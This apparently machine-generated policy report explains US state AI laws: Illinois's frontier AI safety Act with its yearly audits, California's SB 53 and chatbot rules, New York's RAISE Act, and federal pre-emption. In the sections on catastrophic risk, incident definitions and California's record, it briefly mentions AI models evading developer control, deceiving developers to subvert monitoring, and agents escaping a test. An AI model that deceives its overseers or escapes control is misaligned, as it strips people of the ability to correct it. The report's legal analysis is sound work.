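# State AI laws as a model for federal policy: Illinois's frontier AI law, California's chatbot rules for children, and federal pre-emption

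## Who makes AI law in the United States, and what is pre-emption?

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. State legislatures, led by California, New York and Illinois, have written most of the binding rules for companies that build the most capable AI systems or offer chatbots to children. President Trump's administration believes many state AI laws hold the industry back, and it wants Congress to replace them with one national standard. Much of the dispute over this plan, and over what the president can do before Congress acts, concerns pre-emption, which is the displacement of state law by federal law.

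### Why the states moved first

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, found no federal statute that gives broad authority over the development or use of AI, only narrower provisions. Congress has not stopped the states from acting either. In the summer of 2025 it came close to barring them from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. House Republicans then tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

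States don't need federal permission to pass AI laws, because each has a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its people, which the Supreme Court calls the "police power". The federal government has no such general power and must find authority for each law in the Constitution. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. After governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several sweeping bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias in AI systems, legislators introduced more targeted ones.

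### Two kinds of state law

Two families of these laws matter most here, and they have little in common beyond the word "AI".

Frontier-model laws apply to developers, the companies that train the models. The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose system that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. The heaviest duties apply to only a few companies, the "large frontier developers" whose annual revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The usual examples are a biological weapon attack and a very large hack. California's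 law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also requires a yearly outside audit.

Companion-chatbot laws apply to operators. In California, an operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, whether or not they trained the underlying model. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations, with some listed exemptions. These laws cover harm to the user, especially a child, and set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. California passed its first such law, SB 243, in 2025, and Adam's Law, which sets rules for chatbots used by people under 18, in 2026.

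A ten-person start-up that rents a model from a large laboratory and sells a virtual friend to teenagers may have many obligations under the chatbot laws and none under the frontier laws. The reverse is true of a laboratory that trains a frontier model and sells it only for industrial use. A company that trains a frontier model and also sells a virtual friend to teenagers has to comply with both sets of laws.

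Federal politicians have also treated child-safety laws differently from frontier AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would likewise displace state rules on catastrophic risk while keeping state authority over child safety, according to Capitol Releases.

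### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it prevails over conflicting state law. The clause doesn't specify when federal law displaces state law, a question the Supreme Court has answered mainly by asking what Congress intended. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) sort the Court's answers into express, field and conflict pre-emption in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress.

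To see how these differ, suppose a state requires every chatbot to show users an hourly warning that they are talking to a machine.

Express pre-emption is the clearest threat to a state rule requiring chatbots to give hourly warnings. Congress could pass a chatbot statute that forbids states to require any warnings "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, a formula already used in federal pesticide law. If the federal statute required no hourly warning, the state's rule would be pre-empted. The statute's wording, sometimes a single noun, would determine what other state law it pre-empted. If it banned state "requirements", a family suing a chatbot company in state court for negligently failing to warn their son would probably lose, because the Supreme Court ordinarily reads that word as covering the duties judges enforce in such suits. But in a 2002 case about boat safety, the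 Court held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" covered only what legislatures and agencies enact, so injured people could still sue.

Congress can also displace state law without mentioning it. If Congress created an agency to license every chatbot, approve the wording of every notice and inspect the companies, a court might conclude that Congress had taken over the whole subject and left the states no room. This is called field pre-emption. The hourly warning would then be invalid even if it supported the federal rules, because a state may not add to the rules in a field that the federal government occupies. The Supreme Court has found such fields in nuclear safety, aircraft noise and locomotive equipment, and also where the federal interest is especially dominant, as in the registration of foreigners.

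Courts should be slow to conclude that Congress has occupied a field, though. Adkins and colleagues point out that Congress often writes detailed statutes without meaning to shut the states out. A state law that applies to all businesses alike is also more likely to survive than one aimed at the industry the federal statute regulates. There is no federal AI licensing scheme, so a court would now have very little from which to infer that Congress has occupied the field of AI.

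Conflict pre-emption requires only that a state rule clash with a federal one. If a federal regulation barred chatbots from interrupting users with notices more than once every two hours, no company could obey both that regulation and the state's rule, and the state's rule would give way. In the Supreme Court's example, a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil would defeat a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. In a 2013 case about generic drugs, the Court rejected the argument that a seller could avoid such a conflict by no longer selling the product, because accepting it would leave almost nothing of the doctrine.

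A state law can conflict with federal law even when a company could comply with both. Suppose a federal agency let companies choose between a pop-up, a spoken reminder and a permanent label because it wanted to find out which ones people notice. A state law requiring an hourly pop-up would defeat the purpose of that choice, and a court might strike it down as an obstacle to federal goals. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Department of Transportation had wanted carmakers to try a mix of airbags and other restraints, so the Court threw out a state-law claim that faulted Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag. In 2011, the Court allowed a similar claim about seatbelts because letting carmakers choose the type of seatbelt had not been an important federal aim.

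This last doctrine is the least secure. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon it, and Thomas has complained that it lets judges invalidate state laws based on purposes not found in the statute. That was still a minority view when Adkins and colleagues wrote in 2023.

In principle, judges apply a "presumption against preemption": they assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers unless it made that purpose clear. The presumption seems to fit a law about warnings to consumers. But the Supreme Court has applied it erratically, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply where a federal statute contains an express pre-emption clause. A state would therefore be unwise to rely on it to defend its chatbot law.

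### Floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress passes its own rule requiring a warning every three hours. The effect on the state's hourly rule depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling.

A floor is a minimum. Under a floor, every chatbot in the country must give the warning at least every three hours, but a state may still require it hourly. Congress can make this explicit with a savings clause, which protects some category of state law from pre-emption. The federal statute on electronic money transfers has a savings clause under which a state law is not inconsistent with the statute if it gives consumers greater protection.

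A federal ceiling is the strictest rule that a state may impose. If the three-hour rule is a ceiling, the hourly rule is void. A federal rule can also be both a floor and a ceiling. In car safety, for example, a state standard must be identical to any federal standard that covers the same matter.

Congress could also set a ceiling without a floor, by forbidding states to require warnings while requiring none itself. A moratorium, meaning a federal ban for a fixed time on making or enforcing state AI laws, has this effect if no federal rules come with it. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 had no such rules.

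These terms are common in the political debate. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs a campaign group called the Tech Oversight Project, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Haworth's objection was to what the states would lose in exchange for a federal rule, so a person could share it and still want a strict federal law.

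### What the federal government can do without a new statute

Since Congress has not passed a pre-emption law, the administration has had to look for other tools.

One is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. It places some limits on state laws even where Congress has not used that power, though Eule notes in *Dormant Commerce Clause* that the text contains no explicit restriction. Laws that favour local firms are most at risk, so a state that excused its own companies from the hourly warning would probably lose in court. A law that treats everyone alike is at risk only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

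Congress can also influence state laws by attaching conditions to the grants it makes to states. A state that dislikes a condition can keep its law and go without the grant. Its law remains legally in force, although a state that badly needs the money may see little practical difference between this and pre-emption. The grant programme at issue in the AI dispute is BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal fund for broadband.

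The administration started using both tools through an executive order, which is a published instruction from the president to federal agencies. An executive order can direct agencies to sue a state or review their own grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) notes that Trump's order of December 2025 does not pre-empt any state AI law, and could not. Companies in that state would still have to show the hourly warning even if the president denounced it.

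A valid regulation from a federal agency can pre-empt state law, as a statute can, but the agency needs authority from Congress to issue it. Whether any agency has that authority over AI is disputed. The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

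### Main events since October 2025

- October 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs SB 243, the state's first companion-chatbot law.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- January 1, 2026: SB 53, California's frontier-model law, takes effect.
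- January 9, 2026: the Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts.
- March 20, 2026: the White House sends Congress a pre-emption framework, which changes no law by itself, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois Act.
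- July 23, 2026: the FRONTIER Act goes to committee in the House, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- September 10, 2026: Newsom signs Adam's Law.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, a result that will not end the patchwork of state laws in the view of Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

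## What does Illinois's AI law require of the largest developers?

Illinois legislators borrowed most of their frontier-model law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The three laws now share nearly the same definitions, thresholds and core duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The big difference is that only Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

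### Which companies have duties

A company's duties under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* depend on two thresholds shared by all three states, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model.

Later training counts towards the computing total. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first run and another 2 × 10^25 in later rounds has therefore built a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage does alone. The revenue total includes affiliates and every line of business, so a laboratory with few sales of its own still counts as large if it belongs to a big technology group.

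Neither number measures what a model can do, so a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power might owe nothing under the Act until the legislature changed the threshold. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the Agency"), which administers the Act, must send legislators a yearly report from January 2029 and can recommend amendments in it. California's law specifically requires the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute.

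Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. The rest of the Act applies only to large developers.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It is not enough that an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

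- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's wording on human oversight affects which attacks count. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company and causes $2 billion of damage. That probably falls outside the definition, because people supervised the attack throughout. If the gang had given the model a target and left it to work alone for a week, the same damage would probably count.

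The Act excludes some risks and harms from what it treats as catastrophic risk. Information that a model provides does not count if people can already find it, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a nerve agent recipe that is already available in a university library would not count. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property damage does not include a fall in a company's share price.

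Most of the harms people now complain about, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, fall well outside this definition. Thousands of small frauds would not meet it either, unless a court could treat them as one incident.

### The safety framework and the report on each model

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act requires the framework to cover ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover recognised standards, outside assessors, updates, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use.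 Finally, it must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model.

The Act lets each developer decide which tests its models must pass and when to hold a model back. Since the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own framework, companies have some reason to promise little. But the frameworks are public, so researchers, journalists and rivals can compare them, which discourages weak promises. A developer must also review its framework every year. It may weaken its promises, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

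Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires these summaries to be machine-readable. A developer can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

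### Internal use and incidents

A company that keeps a model for its own staff has not released it, so it owes no transparency report, however capable the model is. But the Act requires a large developer to send the Agency a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. These summaries are due every three months, or on another schedule acceptable to the Agency, and are exempt from public-records requests. The developer has to summarize only the assessments it makes, so how much the Agency learns will depend on how often the developer's framework commits it to assess these risks.

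A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

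The Act defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception can qualify before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights in 2028 but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft under this Act. That looks like a serious gap, since a warning is most useful before any harm occurs.

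Members of the public can report incidents too. The Agency must review what developers send and may review what the public sends.

### Registration, fees and whistleblowers

From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names, its offices in the state, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need list only holders of 50% or more, and many will have no such holder. Companies renew the statement each year, or sooner if something material changes, and the Agency publishes a list of those that have filed.

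The large developers split the cost of administering the Act through their fees. A company that operates without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Act gives the Agency no grounds to reject a developer because its models are dangerous, so it creates a register rather than a licensing scheme.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish their reports to the Agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and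 share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel in almost the same words as Illinois's Act, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts the Illinois channel as an improvement. Illinois's actual additions are smaller: covered employees may take their concerns to the Agency, and the legislature wrote the new Act into the state's general Whistleblower Act, which also protects other employees. California gives safety staff more help in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

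The law has at least one drafting error. Illinois exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption cites Section 30 of the Act, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A federal bill that copies the text should correct the citation.

### Who performs the yearly audit, and what they see

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would have to hire auditors from April 1. The Act has no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or later.

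The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings.

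Under these rules, a company chooses and pays the firm that audits it. Financial auditing has the same familiar weakness, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Act relies on disclosure to address this. The audit report must name the people involved, state their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm managed them. The Act doesn't require companies to change auditors after some number of years, and no state official has to approve the choice.

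Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read this material on company premises, forbid notes and copies, and bind them to confidentiality. These restrictions make sense because a leaked account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. But not having notes may make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the company disputes.

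The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also set out any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations, and describe the auditor's methods and evidence. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, gives examples of possible controls: a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to management.

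Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

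State officials thus receive the same redacted report as everyone else, and even if they ask for access, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. But its public-records section exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from disclosure, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes. Presumably the attorney general could obtain one in a lawsuit.

### What the audit does not test

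An auditor under the Act checks compliance, not whether the developer's models are safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside biologists will test whether each new model could help someone make weapons, and that a committee will read their findings before release. The auditor can check that the biologists did the tests and that the committee met, but is not asked to judge whether two biologists were enough or whether the committee should have stopped the release.

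Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill. He acknowledged in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a developer could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He would like a later law to have outsiders assess a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

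The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describe the audit as a check on compliance with the Act's requirements, but the text limits it to "this Section". Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but an auditor has no clear duty to check whether a given report reached the Agency within 72 hours.

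A company that gets a bad audit report faces no automatic penalty and can keep selling its models. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework, and a published list of deviations would help start such a case.

### Can anyone do these audits?

The audit clause drew most of the opposition in Springfield, the state capital. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Jeremy Kudon, director of an industry group called the American Innovators Network, also complained that the bill was unclear about what an audit would be based on, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The Act requires auditors to follow "generally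 accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that language comes from financial auditing, where accountants have had decades to agree on what it means.

The complaint applies more to some parts of the audit than to others. An auditor needs little judgment to check whether a company ran a test it promised. Deciding whether the company has "substantially complied" overall, or whether its safety chief has real authority, is much more subjective, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

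Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no audit experience or may not be independent enough. It suggests that developers start looking early and consider related fields such as cybersecurity auditing.

At a hearing in May 2026, Wisor answered that small firms specialising in AI evaluation and large accountancies such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the audits. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, added that the support of several AI companies showed they could comply. Since so few companies are large frontier developers, a handful of competent auditors would probably be enough. Their independence may be the greater worry, because auditors with so few potential clients would know that losing one would hurt their business.

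New York's bill also originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed the requirement before it could be tried, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Dougherty reported that New York still requires one audit when a company first reaches the size threshold, but the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include that requirement.

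### Deadlines and fines in the three states

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Registration by large developers | Renewed every year, with fees | None | Renewed every two years, with fees |
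| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at noon on March 1, 2028, and already knows enough to form a reasonable belief about what has happened. It must report the incident to Illinois and New York by noon on March 4, and to California by March 16. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require it to alert a suitable authority by noon on March 2. A company that operates across the country will probably send one report to all three states by March 4, which makes California's longer deadline largely irrelevant.

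A developer that misses the Illinois deadline can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that the penalties can reach, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, they are 0.005% and 0.015%. A company that broke several duties could face several fines, but sums like these seem unlikely to deter a very large developer by themselves. Bad publicity probably matters more, as does the risk that a published admission is used in another lawsuit, because the Act leaves existing legal claims intact.

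Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident would break the law without facing a fine under the penalty clause. The clause also doesn't list retaliation against whistleblowers as conduct that can be fined, so a whistleblower would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### Why the Act starts in two stages

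Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). That includes the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, incident reporting, registration and whistleblowers. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect on January 1, 2028.

The gap gives companies and auditors a year to prepare. It also means that in 2027 a large developer must summarise the assessments it has made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require it to have. This should cause little trouble, because California has required a framework since January 2026. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin.

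### Equivalent federal rules

Under the Illinois Act, the Agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, and developers may then follow these in place of the Act. The federal rule must have incident-reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also be intended to deal with catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's, and it must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

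A developer that chooses this route declares its choice to the Agency, and Illinois then treats it as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it violates that standard, it also violates the Illinois Act.

California and New York have similar clauses, but theirs excuse a developer only from the state's incident-reporting rules, and neither requires a federal audit. Illinois's test is harder to meet, but a federal rule that met it could substitute for the whole Act.

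This differs from pre-emption because the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. If Congress set a weak minimum standard, Illinois could keep enforcing its own law. The clause would hardly matter if Congress barred states from exceeding the federal standard, because Illinois's stricter duties would be void anyway.

Guidance from a federal agency can qualify without any action by Congress. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review without audits would not satisfy Illinois, but the firm suggests that a later federal framework could if it included audits, incident reporting and risk assessment.

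The audit condition in Illinois's test of equivalence calls for audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but Illinois's law does not clearly require its own auditors to check incident reporting. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit clause word for word might therefore not count as equivalent.

### The bar on local rules

Illinois cities above a certain size have "home rule", a power under the state constitution to govern their own affairs unless the legislature reserves a subject for the state. The Act reserves the regulation of frontier models, so Chicago cannot pass its own frontier law. The clause mentions only frontier models, so it would not stop a city from making rules for chatbots in its public libraries, for example. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of it as a ban on local regulation of AI is therefore too broad.

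California's SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's Act has no equivalent. Legislators in California and Illinois evidently recognized that many overlapping rules would be burdensome, at least when those rules would have come from their own cities.

### How the Act passed, and who objected

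The bill had support from both parties. The Senate adopted four amendments and passed it 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The five senators who voted against it were Republicans, as were several of its sponsors. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it.

Governor Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action, saying before he signed it that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". He and the sponsors hope that the three states will set a national standard. The lawmakers estimate that those states have about 20% of the country's population but about 40% of its AI market. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that aligned state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel".

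The market estimate is rough, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. A company is unlikely to use one safety procedure for models it sells in Chicago and another for models it sells in Dallas. If Illinois makes it publish a framework and an audit report, people in Texas can read them too. A duty that only Illinois legislators voted for can therefore bind a company's conduct across the country, which is a large part of what the law's critics dislike.

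Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* that some of those critics argued the Act suits the leading AI companies and raises barriers for start-ups. Kudon objected mainly to the audit and called everything else in the Act "defensible". He also said the major companies were in effect regulating themselves. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic fit that suspicion, but they fit equally well with Didech's reading that the companies backed the bill because they could comply with it.

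The law seems to pose little barrier to most start-ups, because a company with revenue below $500 million needs no audit or framework and pays no fee. It is more likely to be a barrier for companies just above that threshold. An audit probably costs a company with $510 million of revenue a much larger share of its income than it costs a company with $20 billion, and the smaller company may be trying to catch up with the larger one.

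Kudon also worried about businesses that adapt open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The Act's text is unclear, but the computing total includes the original training run, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model could arguably become a frontier developer itself. It would have to publish the short report and report critical safety incidents. But it would not need an audit, or face the Act's civil penalties for missing those reports, unless its revenue passed $500 million.

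## What have California's and New York's frontier AI laws changed so far?

Nearly all the evidence on how the state frontier laws work comes from California, because New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. In its first eleven months, California's SB 53 has turned some voluntary safety policies into legal duties, but the state has not announced a fine or lawsuit under it. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had escaped from a test, it relied on much older laws.

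### How the common text arose

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta lobbied against it too, arguing that its safety requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation, according to *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, records what AI companies have said about such laws.

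Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders check their claims. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first dealt mostly with whistleblowers. He then added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

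SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection to rules based on size can't have been decisive. Companies' duties changed much more. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a company's decision to release a dangerous model, whereas SB 53 leaves the company to decide how to manage catastrophic risk and lets the state act if it breaks its own published rules or misleads people about them. Legislators also removed a clause that would have required outside audits from 2030, although the experts had favoured outside checks.

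The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed it through several groups it belonged to, including Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

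These are the main duties and penalties that the two states dropped:

| Stronger rule | Where it appeared | What the final laws have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 1047; RAISE Act as first passed | The developer must follow its own framework |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | No equivalent |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047; drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
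| Larger fines | SB 1047: 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%; RAISE Act: $10 million, then $30 million | California: $1 million; New York: $1 million, then $3 million |

The gap between the fines under SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the cost of the computing used to train a model. For a training run whose computing cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But those larger fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a company that only failed to publish required information would not have faced them.

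*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern more widely. The most demanding bills failed, and those that became law mostly reflected what the industry was already doing.

### Which developers have published frameworks

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. It also describes what the company does to reduce these risks and how it would respond to an incident.

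Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. It liked that SB 53 requires transparency but leaves developers free to choose their safety measures, and that it exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. Anthropic has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from the one the state enforces. A company with two such documents can make cautious promises in the enforceable document and more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. SB 53 offers some protection against this because it also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them.

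OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. Both companies have published policies of this kind since 2023, but under SB 53 a developer can now be fined just for breaking its framework. In 2024, a developer that departed from its voluntary policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers.

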